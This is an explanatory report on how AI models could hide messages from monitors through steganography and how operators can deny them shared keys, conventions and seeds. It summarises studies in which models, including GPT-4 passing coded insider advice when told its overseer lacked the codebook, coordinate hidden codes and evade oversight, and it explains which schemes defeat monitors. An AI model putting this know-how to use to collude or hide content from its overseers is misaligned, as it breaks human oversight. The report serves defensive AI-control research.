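# Denying AI encoders and decoders a shared key or convention

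## What an encoder and a decoder must share

Steganography hides a message inside another that looks ordinary, so that outsiders won't notice it. Cryptography makes a message unreadable to outsiders, but they can still tell that one is being sent. For most of steganography's history, humans wrote and read the hidden messages. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* mentions the Greeks, who received a warning of Xerxes' intentions underneath the wax of a writing tablet. The subject now matters to AI safety because language models, which generate text a word or word fragment at a time, read one another's output, and people try to supervise them by reading it too. A model that could hide a message in a routine report for another model to extract would escape that supervision.

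The reader of a hidden message has to know how the writer encoded it. Without that knowledge, nobody can use the message, even if it is still in the text. A defender can therefore target what the writer and reader share rather than the text itself, but first needs to know what that is.

### The prisoners' problem

Anderson traces the open scientific study of the subject to 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden. If he sees anything encrypted, he puts them in solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in innocent-looking letters.

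Simmons had in mind a plan by the United States and the Soviet Union to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment could smuggle out more. Simmons's solution was to hide the extra information in the part of a message that proves it genuine. According to *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a message with *r* bits of authentication can carry some smaller number *l* of hidden bits without changing the open text, if the sender accepts that only *r* − *l* bits remain to guard against forgery.

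In the AI version, the encoder is the model that hides a message in its output, and the decoder is the model that reads the message. They may be two instances, meaning two running copies of a model, each with its own context (the instructions, documents, tool results and earlier messages it reads). They may also be one model at two moments. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a model could hide a message in an early passage of that reasoning and use it when writing a later one. The cover text is the ordinary-looking text that carries the message.

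The warden becomes the monitor, a person or program that inspects the output. A passive monitor only reads the output, while an active monitor can also change it, as American postal censors did with letters in the Second World War. Anderson describes one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem for AI agents and distinguishes monitors that see only the messages from monitors that can inspect the agents' internal states.

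### Convention and key

The encoder and decoder share a convention, a rule that links outputs to hidden meanings, so that the decoder can read the hidden message. They also share a key, a secret value that prevents the monitor from reading it.

Suppose an encoder has to pass on one of four secret values and can end its report with one of four harmless sentences. A code assigns each value a different sentence. The first value can take any of the four sentences, the second any of the remaining three, and so on, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes. If the encoder and decoder use the same code, the decoder is right every time and each report carries two hidden bits.

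If the encoder and decoder each pick a code at random, they pick the same one 1 time in 24. Of the 24 equally likely pairings, 9 agree on no value, 8 on one, 6 on two and 1 on all four. Agreement on exactly three is impossible, because the fourth would then have to agree as well. On average they agree on one value in four, so the decoder is right 25% of the time, the same as if it guessed without reading the report. With sixteen values and sixteen sentences there are more than 20 trillion codes, and the decoder's score under random choice drops to 1 in 16. Language models do not choose at random, so how often two of them pick the same code has to be measured.

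The shared convention raises the decoder's accuracy from 25% to 100%, but a monitor who learns it does just as well. Suppose the encoder and decoder also share a key, a secret number from 0 to 3 that is drawn at random for each report. The encoder adds the key to the value, modulo 4, before picking the sentence, and the decoder subtracts it. The accuracy of a monitor who knows the convention but not the key falls to 25%, because each sentence fits all four values equally well. A list of such random keys, each used only once, is called a one-time pad.

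If an encoder and decoder are denied a shared key, they can still communicate using the code without one, but any monitor that works out the code can read their messages too. The decoder does no better than chance if they are denied a shared convention.

Anderson borrows from cryptography the assumption that the warden knows the mechanism, so security depends on the key alone. Formal definitions still include this assumption. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), the warden knows everything about the scheme except the key, including the language model and its tokenizer (the routine that cuts text into the units a model works with). Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) use the word more loosely in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, calling the encoding rule and the language model together "the key". Anyone with the same rule, model and opening text can decode their messages,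 so these items serve as a convention.

An obscure convention can partly substitute for a key until the monitor figures it out. For example, AI agents trained together to cooperate develop habits that a newcomer cannot follow, and they score worse with independently trained partners than with one another. The size of that gap measures how private the convention is, according to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026).

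An encoder and a decoder can also do without a shared secret. In public-key cryptography, the decoder publishes a public key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret the private key that unlocks it. Anderson showed, contrary to the general belief at the time, that this works for hidden messages too. The encoder locks its message with the decoder's public key, which makes the message look like random noise, and places the noise where anyone can extract it but only the decoder can unlock it. However, every possible recipient has to try to unlock every message, and the simple form of the scheme fails against an active monitor. The encoder and decoder also still need a convention about where in the text the noise sits. A defender who finds no shared secret therefore cannot rule out a channel that the monitor cannot read.

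### What each family of schemes demands

Motwani and colleagues sort steganography into three families and list what both ends have to know in advance for each.

| What both ends must know | Covertext modification | Complexity-theoretic | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel alphabet | yes | yes | yes |
| Encoding function | yes | yes | yes |
| Decoding function | yes | yes | yes |
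| Sampling temperature | no | yes | yes |
| Public keys or a shared pseudorandom generator | no | yes | no |
| Shared one-time pad | no | no | yes |

In covertext modification, the oldest family of schemes, the sender alters a finished text and relies on the monitor to overlook the changes. Complexity-theoretic schemes withstand any monitor with realistic limits on computing power. Perfect information-theoretic schemes give texts that carry messages exactly the same statistics as texts that carry none, so no amount of computing would help the monitor tell them apart.

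The top three rows are the convention, which sets which symbols count, how to put a message in and how to get it out. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words. It matters when the encoder hides bits in the model's random choices, because the decoder then has to work out how likely each word was. The last two rows are key material. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random, so an encoder and decoder with the same seed can produce the same sequence.

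In the table, the schemes that better withstand a capable monitor also require the encoder and decoder to share more. This helps a defender somewhat, because there is more to take away. *Detecting Covert Collusion* likewise concludes that the secure schemes built on language models all need resources that only the two parties hold. The crude schemes need only a convention, so they will be the hardest to stop by denying what the two ends share, but they are also the ones an ordinary monitor has the best chance of catching.

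Schemes that generate fresh text also need two things missing from the table, the same model and the same preceding text at both ends, because the decoder has to reconstruct the probabilities from which the encoder chose. Ziegler and colleagues had sender and receiver use the exact same model and a predetermined context. Seven years later, the standard list has hardly changed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) has the parties agree on embedding and extracting functions, a model, a prompt and a key, and *HiTMS* (2026) adds the tokenizer. According to *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), decoding in the usual schemes fails if the two prompts differ. These requirements are loosening, however. *STEALTH* (2026) tolerates mismatched deployments and even different models at the two ends, so a defender cannot treat the 2024 table as a fixed minimum.

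A model can also know a scheme without having the skill to carry it out. In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, a talk on the research behind the table, the speaker thought the models of the time were unlikely to sustain the secure schemes without outside tools to do the cryptography. Those models are now several generations old, but the point about tools is less dated, because a tool supplies both skill and shared material.

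### Knowing that the other end knows

A fact available to both the encoder and the decoder becomes a convention only when each can predict that the other will use it as a code. Suppose an operator gives two instances the same style guide, which contains a numbered list of four stock phrases. The encoder could use the numbering as its code, but this helps only if the decoder also uses the numbering to decode. The encoder has reason to try it only if it predicts that the decoder will do so, which depends on what the decoder predicts about the encoder, and so on.

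A fact is common knowledge when all parties know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is weaker and requires only that all parties know the fact. Motwani and colleagues draw on a result in distributed computing by Halpern and Moses, which shows that common knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for exact coordination. In practice, weaker forms often suffice, such as when each party thinks it very likely that the other knows. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that whether AI agents coordinate by this kind of reasoning at all is an open question. Two copies of a model might pick the same code because they share the same tendencies, without reasoning about each other.

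If the common knowledge of the encoder and decoder contains exactly one candidate for the set of hidden messages, the encoding rule and the decoding rule, they can use the channel immediately. If it contains several, they need a way to choose the same one, such as a focal point (or Schelling point), the option that parties who cannot communicate tend to choose because each expects the other to choose it. Whether a single focal point exists depends partly on whether the same things stand out to both parties, a condition that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes mathematically.

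It also matters where the knowledge is stored. Motwani and colleagues call what an agent has in its context local knowledge, and what it has in its weights (the network's numbers, set in training) global knowledge. An operator can read and edit the context. The weights come from training on an enormous body of text, and nobody can tell what a model knows by reading them.

The two kinds interact. If all agents have identical weights, and their instructions include that fact, then everything in the weights counts as common knowledge among them. A line in a prompt telling an instance that it is working with a copy of itself is therefore also a shared resource, and it is easy to delete. Similarly, as long as web pages do not change, whatever two agents would find with the same query is common knowledge between them, provided that common knowledge also leads them to the query.

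### An inventory of shared resources

The defender's first step is therefore to list what the encoder and decoder have in common. The entries below describe ordinary deployments, and an operator would have to check each against the actual system.

| Resource | Earlier and later parts of one model's reasoning | Two instances of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identical | Identical, unless someone has trained one of them further | Different, though one may descend from the other |
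| Training text | Identical | Identical, with the same exception | Large overlap wherever developers used the same public text; extent usually unknown |
| Prompts | Identical | Common to both wherever the operator reuses a template | Common to both wherever the operator reuses a template |
| Files and tool results | Everything in the context so far | Whatever both can open, including the web | Whatever both can open, including the web |
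| Clocks | Any date or time already in the context | Any date or time that both can see | Any date or time that both can see |
| Seeds and other random values | Any random value already in the context | Any seed, request number or identifier that both can see | Any seed, request number or identifier that both can see |
| Past exchanges | The entire earlier text | Messages, common memory and logs; nothing if the instances are isolated | Messages, common memory and logs; nothing if the models are isolated |

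The columns for two instances and for two different models differ only in the top two rows, because switching to a different model changes only the weights and some of the training text. The other entries result from the operator's own choices, so they are the easiest to change. In a single model's reasoning, however, the model writes the later part after reading everything it wrote in the earlier part, and an operator can't remove that overlap without removing the reasoning.

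Two copies can still agree more often than chance when the cells in the lower rows are empty. Isolated instances with no shared history still share tendencies from their training, and *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) attributes any agreement between them to these tendencies. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) reports that how reliably agents can settle on compatible schemes appears to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge, though the work behind this claim is preliminary. Even a shared clock may be more useful than it seems, since a model can in principle compute random-looking values from any input that both ends see.

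The inventory also needs a column for the monitor. An item that the encoder, decoder and monitor all hold can serve as a convention but not as a key.

In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 gave coded advice only when it was told that it and the user shared a codebook no one else had. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the experiment is now dated and useful mainly for its design. The researchers cast GPT-4 as an adviser in the finance industry, gave it insider information about four companies, forbade it to pass any of this on, and told it that an overseer monitored every conversation. When a user asked whether to invest in one of the companies, GPT-4 declined to give specific advice. The researchers then added a list of news headlines that doubled as a codebook, with a note that only the model and the user had access to them. GPT-4 now answered the same question with a coded recommendation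 to sell. It refused again when the prompt gave the overseer all the same information, and also when the prompt left out only the claim that the headlines were exclusive.

Motwani and colleagues conclude that the model "seeks to collude only when it knows it will not be caught". Some of their own prompt variations don't fit that conclusion well. When they kept the prohibition but removed the overseer from the prompt, GPT-4 also leaked, and in the answer they print, it then translated its own code into plain English, which is odd for a model intent on secrecy. The headlines also came close to telling the model to use the code, so part of the effect may be that the model was following a suggestion. Still, the answer changed when the description of the monitor's access changed and the headlines stayed the same, which is reason enough to fill in the extra column.

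Another variation had no codebook. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to convey things to the user by talking about the weather and added that the overseer ignored such talk, so the channel came from the prompt. GPT-4 replied with a gloomy forecast full of hints about the company, and another copy without the background guessed what they meant. This was a convention without a key, and a monitor could have guessed just as well. Motwani and colleagues think the difficulty is instead that a monitor would raise many false alarms if it flagged every such message.

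### Why the inventory is never complete

An operator can list prompts, files and clocks, but not the contents of a language model's weights. Another theorem by Motwani and colleagues shows that a full list of what the decoder knows would make detection simple in principle. The operator would delete everything related to steganography from the list and check whether the decoder would still draw the same conclusions from the message, since any difference would be hidden content. The training text might substitute for this list, but Motwani and colleagues point to early evidence that more advanced models can use knowledge beyond what their training text contains.

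Motwani and colleagues offer a theorem that suppressing steganography by black-box optimisation, meaning training that evaluates the model from the outside, is generally intractable if the agents' common knowledge is large enough or unknown. In those cases, we generally can't skip the list and rely on such training to stop the encoder from hiding anything in its outputs. The argument for the theorem has three steps.

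In what follows, *S* is the secret, *U* is the output and *K* is the shared knowledge. Because the decoder has *K*, training should push the conditional mutual information I(*U*; *S* | *K*) to zero. This is the number of bits that the output reveals about the secret to somebody who already knows *K*. The more obvious target is the mutual information I(*U*; *S*), the number of bits that the output reveals by itself. When *S* and *K* are independent, I(*U*; *S* | *K*) is at least as large as I(*U*; *S*) and can be much larger. In the example with four sentences and a secret number, the closing sentence reveals 0 bits about the value by itself, but 2 bits to somebody who also knows the number. Training against I(*U*; *S*) would therefore appear to succeed completely while the channel ran at full capacity.

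The next step is to train against the second quantity instead, which requires the defender to have *K* or cover every *K* the agents might be using. A 100-bit one-time pad has 2^100 possible values, about 1.3 × 10^30, and each extra bit doubles the number.

A defender who knows *K* can still miss a hidden message, because *K* may contain a public key whose private counterpart only the decoder holds. The decoder can then decrypt the message, but the defender cannot and so measures almost no hidden information in the output.

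This short argument is not a full proof of computational hardness. Its hard cases assume that a pad or private key is already in place and that the encoder can use it. A code made from four stock phrases in a style guide is much smaller, and training might well remove it. The theorem also covers only training. A scheme that relies on a pad stops working when either end loses the pad, so a defender can break it by removing the pad from one end, without finding everything else the two ends share.

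## How often models agree on a code without communicating

An encoder and a decoder without a shared key or any communication can still use the same code if they independently choose it. A defender who removes their shared secrets therefore needs to know how often this happens. Researchers have begun to measure it in language models, using methods that economists developed to study people.

### Focal points

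In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who cannot talk to each other still manage to make the same choice. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do better because they choose numbers that stand out, known as focal points, such as 1, 50 or 100.

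Schelling also tried a game in which two players, A and B, had to name the same side of a coin. A earned slightly more if both said heads, and B if both said tails. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 As and 15 Bs said heads, so most of the Bs settled for the smaller prize to match. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran experiments on pure coordination games, in which both players earn the same amount whichever option they match on. Experiments of this kind have repeatedly found that people match more often than they would by choosing at random, although only the labels distinguish the options.

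According to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, if players see two options as interchangeable, neither can stand out as the focal point. In the earlier example, four sentences stand for four secret values, which gives 24 possible codes. Nothing makes most of these codes stand out. But if the values and the sentences both appear in numbered lists, one code pairs first with first, second with second and so on, and two copies of a model can both find it without communicating.

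Identical models can sometimes agree on a code even when no option stands out. If both rank the options in the same way, any small quirk they share will break a tie. Two copies that read exactly the same text and always give their most likely answer will agree every time. But an encoder and a decoder seldom read exactly the same text, because they have different jobs.

Economists disagree about how people find focal points. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players share beliefs about what people are inclined to choose before they think about it, and build on those beliefs. In the theory of team reasoning, players look for the choice that would serve them as a pair. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The same question arises for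 models, and the answer matters to a defender. A defender can measure a model's inclinations by running it many times and counting its answers, but the ability to reason about a partner might improve with each new model.

### The coordination index

The usual measure of agreement is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. Suppose there are *n* players, and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*. Then

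CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The numerator counts the ways to draw two players who agree, and the denominator counts the ways to draw any two. If ten runs of a model split 6, 3 and 1 among three options, the numerator is 30 + 6 + 0 = 36 and the denominator is 90, so the index is 0.40. Random choice among three options gives 0.33 on average.

With only ten runs, a random chooser's index has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so random choice could easily produce a score of 0.40. With 90 runs and five options, the standard deviation falls to about 0.006, so even a weak tendency is detectable.

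To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index averages 1 for random choice, and its maximum is the number of options. The split of 6, 3 and 1 scores 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 out of a possible 3.

The index treats all players as alike, which is a weakness for a defender's purposes. Suppose the encoder's ten runs split 6, 3 and 1 across three codes, and the decoder's split 1, 3 and 6 across the same three codes, because their instructions differ. Each set of runs has an index of 0.40. But a random encoder run matches a random decoder run with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21, which is worse than chance. A defender should therefore collect the encoder's and the decoder's answers separately, each under its own instructions, and compare one set with the other.

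### People and models on the same questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares more than 20 models with people. The human answers come from Bardsley and colleagues, who tested around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham using 14 multiple-choice questions for each city. Participants answered under three instructions. Under "pick", they simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to name the option a random partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option.

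The researchers asked the models each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. Their main results pool seven models whose weights anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. All seven are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

Under "pick", the models matched one another more often than people did. Under "guess" and "coordinate", they matched about as often as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly less often on the Nottingham ones.

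Models agree more than people under "pick" because people follow their own tastes, so their answers scatter. People change their answers when they have to match somebody, but models change theirs much less. On the Amsterdam questions, people's normalised index rose from 1.12 under "pick" to 1.85 under "coordinate". For the three Llama models by themselves, which agree more than a mixed pool does, it rose only from 2.02 to 2.24. Most of the models' agreement was present without an instruction to coordinate, so two instances could choose the same code without trying to match.

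One of the Nottingham questions on which models did worst offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. When asked to coordinate, people overwhelmingly chose money, and two random participants matched about 87% of the time. The models leaned towards chocolate and matched about 54% of the time, compared with 56% when they were just picking. Another of these questions offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000 when guessing, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. 1979 works as a focal point for two models as long as both choose by that rule.

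The two GPT-oss models showed no clear improvement in coordination as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, and they sometimes did worse. The larger model's logs often contained increasingly elaborate arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in the list. This is evidence against the idea that models coordinate by working out what a partner will think, at least for these models and questions.

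The experiment's design penalises the arbitrary rule. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and the three random orders begin with different options. Its 90 answers then split 30, 30 and 30, which gives a normalised index of 1.6 out of 5, even though any two copies of the model that see the list in the same order would agree every time. The published scores therefore understate how well "take the first one" would work in a deployment where the encoder and decoder read the same template.

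A sentence in the prompt can also create a focal point. One question asked for a time of the week, and the models split mainly between two answers. When the researchers told them to choose as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all the runs chose Saturday night, and two runs picked at random matched about 95% of the time. On a question about four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When they were advised to choose the option most unlike the others, almost all of them chose Ontario. How often a model agrees with its copies therefore depends on the prompt, so a defender has to measure it with the prompts actually in use.

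### GPT-4 and a copy of itself

Motwani and colleagues came closer to measuring agreement on a code. In a test from OpenAI's evaluation suite, GPT-4 had to choose the number or word it thought a second copy would choose, and two copies matched on a random number 49% of the time. The researchers then told GPT-4 that it was an encoder or a decoder working with a copy of itself, and that the two had to choose the same scheme without communicating.

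| What the copies had to agree on | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a simple scheme | 56% | 40% |
| Steps of a complex scheme | 16% | 20% |
| Python code for a scheme | 22% | 40% |

Two copies of a model did not always agree even at temperature 0, where a model takes its most likely word every time, because the encoder and decoder had different prompts. In the sample prompts for the first task, only the decoder's instructions call the scheme "straightforward". The encoder answered with a modern encryption standard and the decoder with an ancient letter-shifting cipher. The extra word could have caused this mismatch, but one pair of answers cannot show that it did.

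These rates come from older models, and today's may well do better, since agreement on simple and complex schemes rose with general ability among the six models that Motwani and colleagues compared, from GPT-2 upwards. Even GPT-4's rates are hard to interpret, because the tasks had no fixed list of options and therefore no chance level. The 56% rate also covers only agreement on the name of a scheme. Messages may get through less often, because an encoder and decoder that choose the same cipher can still set it differently.

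### Recent models with no scheme supplied

*For Your Eyes Only* tests whether a decoder can recover an encoder's message. The encoder receives two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. The decoder, a separate instance of the same model with no access to the encoder's context, reads both descriptions and guesses which word is the target. The researchers explain the game to both instances but give them no scheme and no hint of what a signal might look like.

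Seven models played the game with 300 pairs of words. Each word in a pair is the target once, and the pair counts as a success only if the decoder finds the target both times. A decoder that always picks the first description fails every pair, and one that guesses at random succeeds on 25% of them.

Under the first condition, the encoder could signal in any way, and it often just stated which word was the target. Under the second, the researchers told the encoder that a reader who knew nothing about the game would flag obvious signals. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, served as that reader, and every trial it flagged counted as a failure.

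| Model | Any signal allowed | Flagged signals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 5% |

Scores in the second column range from far below chance to nearly perfect. Some of the low scores have little to do with disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept revising its plan until it ran out of the 2,500 tokens (words or word fragments) that the researchers allowed, and an unfinished answer counted as a failure. It might have scored much higher with a larger allowance. Most models did about equally well whether the words were near-synonyms, abstract or concrete.

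Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92% is the most worrying number in this literature for a defender who hopes isolation is enough, but the game is close to the easiest possible case. The hidden message is a single bit, and the decoder knows that there is a message and what its two possible meanings are. The checker was weak, and the researchers concede that some signals it let through were arguably explicit. They also warn against reading the results as evidence that models would do this in ordinary work, where nobody has given them a coordination goal.

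### Matching on every detail

Longer messages need codes with more parameters, and the encoder and decoder have to match on all of them. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often choose the same broad family of schemes but seldom match on every parameter.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a scheme has four settings, and two copies match on them with probabilities 0.56, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The first two numbers are roughly GPT-4's rates for a simple scheme and an integer, and the other two are invented. If a match on one setting has no bearing on the others, the copies match on all four with probability

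0.56 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.025,

or about 1 time in 40.

This result may be too reassuring, partly because it depends mostly on the assumption that the matches are independent. The same four rates are compatible with any overall rate from 0 to 0.3, depending on how often the matches occur together. They may often do so, since a well-known scheme tends to have well-known default settings.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* describes a game in which two players each assign every disk on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points on any disk where they disagree. Matching on each disk separately would be hard, but the players can settle the whole board with one rule, giving each disk to whoever sits nearer. GPT-oss-120B played much like an agent that follows this rule. Paired with recorded human choices, it reached a joint score of about 61, compared with 51 for two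 humans. The humans had never played the game with a language model, so the rule must have been obvious enough to work without shared training.

The decoder also doesn't have to get the code right the first time. If the rate of 1 in 40 came from 40 equally likely codes, a decoder that tried all 40 would always try the right one. If some codes were more likely than others, it could try those first. In one of the sample answers that Motwani and colleagues print, the decoder plans to try common schemes in turn until the text becomes readable. Such a decoder might fail a test of whether its written plan matches the encoder's and still read the message.

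Several tries help the decoder only if it can recognise the right one. This is easier with a long message in English, because a wrong code turns it into nonsense. In the example with four values and four sentences, all 24 codes yield a valid value, so trying them all would not help the decoder choose. If a wrong code produces something sensible once in 4,096 attempts, as it would with 12 bits of built-in checking, a decoder that tries 40 codes has about a 1% chance of coming across a false reading. With short messages, the decoder needs a lucky first guess or other help, such as feedback that lets the encoder and decoder learn a code over time.

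### Why a monitor can guess a guessable code

The argument for denying the encoder and decoder a shared secret is that a monitor can then read the hidden message as often, on average, as the decoder does. Without a secret, the decoder can use only its weights, its context and the message to find the code. A monitor that runs the same model on the same context and message has all of these too, so its guesses come from the same distribution.

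Without a shared key, a decoder that is a copy of the encoder will find an obvious code, but so will the monitor, and both will probably miss an obscure one. A shared key would let the decoder read an obscure code that the monitor would probably miss.

The encoder and decoder gain nothing by computing a random-looking number from something in their contexts, such as a date or a file name, and using it as a key. A monitor with the same contexts and the same model can compute the same number if it looks for one or runs its copy of the decoder.

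The monitor has some advantages over the decoder. The decoder may get one chance to read a message, but the monitor can run its copy a hundred times on the same message and see which readings recur. An operator could also test a copy of the encoder. In the example with four values, the operator could give it each value 25 times and record which closing sentence it chose. If the encoder is using the list-order code, those 100 runs would reveal the pattern without any guesswork. The encoder could prevent this only by behaving differently in the test, or by choosing its code so erratically that the decoder couldn't follow it either.

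In Motwani and colleagues' formal model, the monitor that can inspect the agents' internal states can also simulate them in this way. Few real monitors have that much access, and the argument is weaker the less access a monitor has.

### Weaker monitors, missing context and cost

Many defenders prefer not to use a copy of the suspect model as the monitor, since whatever led the encoder to hide a message might also lead the copy to fail to report it. One precaution is to use the copy only to interpret messages, have someone else judge them, and mix in test messages whose hidden content the operator already knows. The alternative is a different, usually weaker model that the operator trusts more, but its default interpretations will differ from the suspect model's.

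*For Your Eyes Only* gives some idea of how much such a monitor would miss. The researchers took 30 pairs of words on which Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus had each succeeded with their own copies, then had each model read the others' descriptions. Flagged signals again counted as failures. The outside readers succeeded on 40% to 83% of the pairs.

| Encoder | Outside reader | Pairs read correctly |
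|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40% |

All of these rates beat the 25% expected by chance, though the lowest is 12 successes in 30 pairs, where guessing would give 7 or 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest player in the main experiment, was also the best outside reader. The other two missed between 30% and 47% of Gemini's signals. So a weaker monitor would still be useful, but an encoder and decoder running the same strong model would keep a real advantage over it. These readers also had the full rules of the game and the two candidate words, which a monitor would not have in practice.

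Matching the agents' ability isn't enough for a monitor to catch hidden messages either. In a test by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages without an overseer catching them about 26% of the time. They warn that as models improve, the advantage may shift to the colluding agents even when the overseer is equally capable. This is consistent with the argument about guessable codes, which requires the monitor to be in the decoder's position. An overseer that reads a message and judges whether it looks suspicious has a different and harder job. The monitor should instead take the decoder's role and use the decoder's instructions to try to read the message.

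The monitor also needs the decoder's context, because anything that only the encoder and decoder have seen can serve as their key. Suppose an operator gives both ends one of 1,000 internal documents, and they derive their code from it. A monitor with complete logs needs one attempt. If the logs omit the document, because the operator withheld it for privacy or cut long contexts to save money, the monitor may have to try up to 1,000 documents. That is still manageable, but a code derived from two such documents would raise the number to a million. Complete logs therefore provide some of the same protection as removing shared material.

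A monitor has to try all 40 codes on every message, while a decoder can limit itself to messages that seem worth the effort. For a million messages, the monitor has to make 40 million attempts, which is trivial if each is a short computation but takes a lot of computing power if each is a call to a large model. Motwani and colleagues note that simulating every agent at runtime could slow the system down. An operator who can't check every message could check a random sample and still have a good chance of noticing a channel in regular use.

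False alarms add to the monitor's work. If a wrong code yields something sensible once in 4,096 attempts, those 40 million attempts on a million innocent messages produce nearly 10,000 false alarms. With 32 bits of built-in checking instead of 12, there would be about one false alarm per 100 million messages. Long hidden messages are therefore the easiest for a monitor to confirm, for the same reason they are for a decoder. With a message of one or two bits, the monitor has almost nothing to check a guess against. To find a channel that small, the operator has to collect the monitor's readings over many messages and check whether they track a secret the operator already knows.

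## Removing shared seeds and other shared randomness

A monitor can read everything a decoder reads only if the encoder and decoder share no secret that the monitor lacks. Random values make the best secrets because nobody can guess them, and ordinary deployments contain plenty, such as sampling seeds, request numbers and exact times. An operator can easily remove most of them. How much this helps depends on what a hidden channel uses randomness for.

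### Shared values and free choices

In a hidden channel, "randomness" can mean either shared randomness or sampling freedom. Shared randomness is a random value that the encoder and decoder both hold and can use as a key. Sampling freedom is the encoder's ability to choose among acceptable outputs, and the encoder conveys the message through that choice.

In the example with four closing sentences, the encoder sends the message through its choice of sentence, and the secret number hides the message from the monitor. If the operator dictates the closing sentence, no message gets through, even though the encoder and decoder still share the number.

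The encoder's freedom in sampling limits how many bits it can send. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a scheme that always decodes correctly cannot carry more bits than the entropy of the encoder's output, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A choice among four equally likely sentences has an entropy of 2 bits. If the encoder has to use one sentence 97% of the time and the other three 1% each to look normal, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

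A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one using a random number derived from a seed. Many of the secure schemes work by taking over the sampler's choice, while a model that hides a message by itself has to do so through the probabilities. Defences that target the sampler may therefore have no effect on a model that hides messages itself. The table applies this distinction to the three families of schemes whose requirements appeared earlier.

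| Measure | Covertext modification | Complexity-theoretic | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every shared secret value | Still works | Secret-key versions fail, public-key versions still work | Fails |
| Have a trusted party draw each token | Still works if the model itself makes the changes | Fails if the scheme has to control the draw | Fails if the scheme has to control the draw |
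| Write at temperature 0 and check by replay | Still works if the model itself makes the changes | Loses its cover, since the monitor expects one particular text | Loses its cover, for the same reason |
| Replace each message with a random equivalent | Fails if the changes fall within what the replacement varies | Fails if the hidden bits do | Fails if the hidden bits do |

### Seed hygiene in order

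An operator should start by drawing an independent seed for each instance, because a common seed can supply a key even if the models never see it. Suppose two instances each have four equally likely ways to continue. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the first option if the number is below 0.25, the second if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. If both samplers use the same seed and draw 0.62 at the same point in the text, both instances write the third option. Two copies that each try to pick a random number could therefore write down the same one and use it as a key. With independent seeds, their choices among the four options would match only 25% of the time.

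The duplication is nearly perfect when the prompts are identical. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reran models on a second system with the same seed and preceding text, and more than 98% of the tokens matched.

Seeds numbered 1, 2, 3 or taken from the clock are not independent enough, because one instance could work out another's. Rinberg and colleagues recommend seeds that come from a trusted cryptographic generator, are too long for anyone to search through, and are tied to a particular request. The operator then uses its own secret key to expand each seed into the sampler's random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues also limit retries, because anyone who can restart a generation until a convenient draw comes up controls the randomness without tampering with the seed. Getting a particular one of four equally likely sentences takes only four attempts on average.

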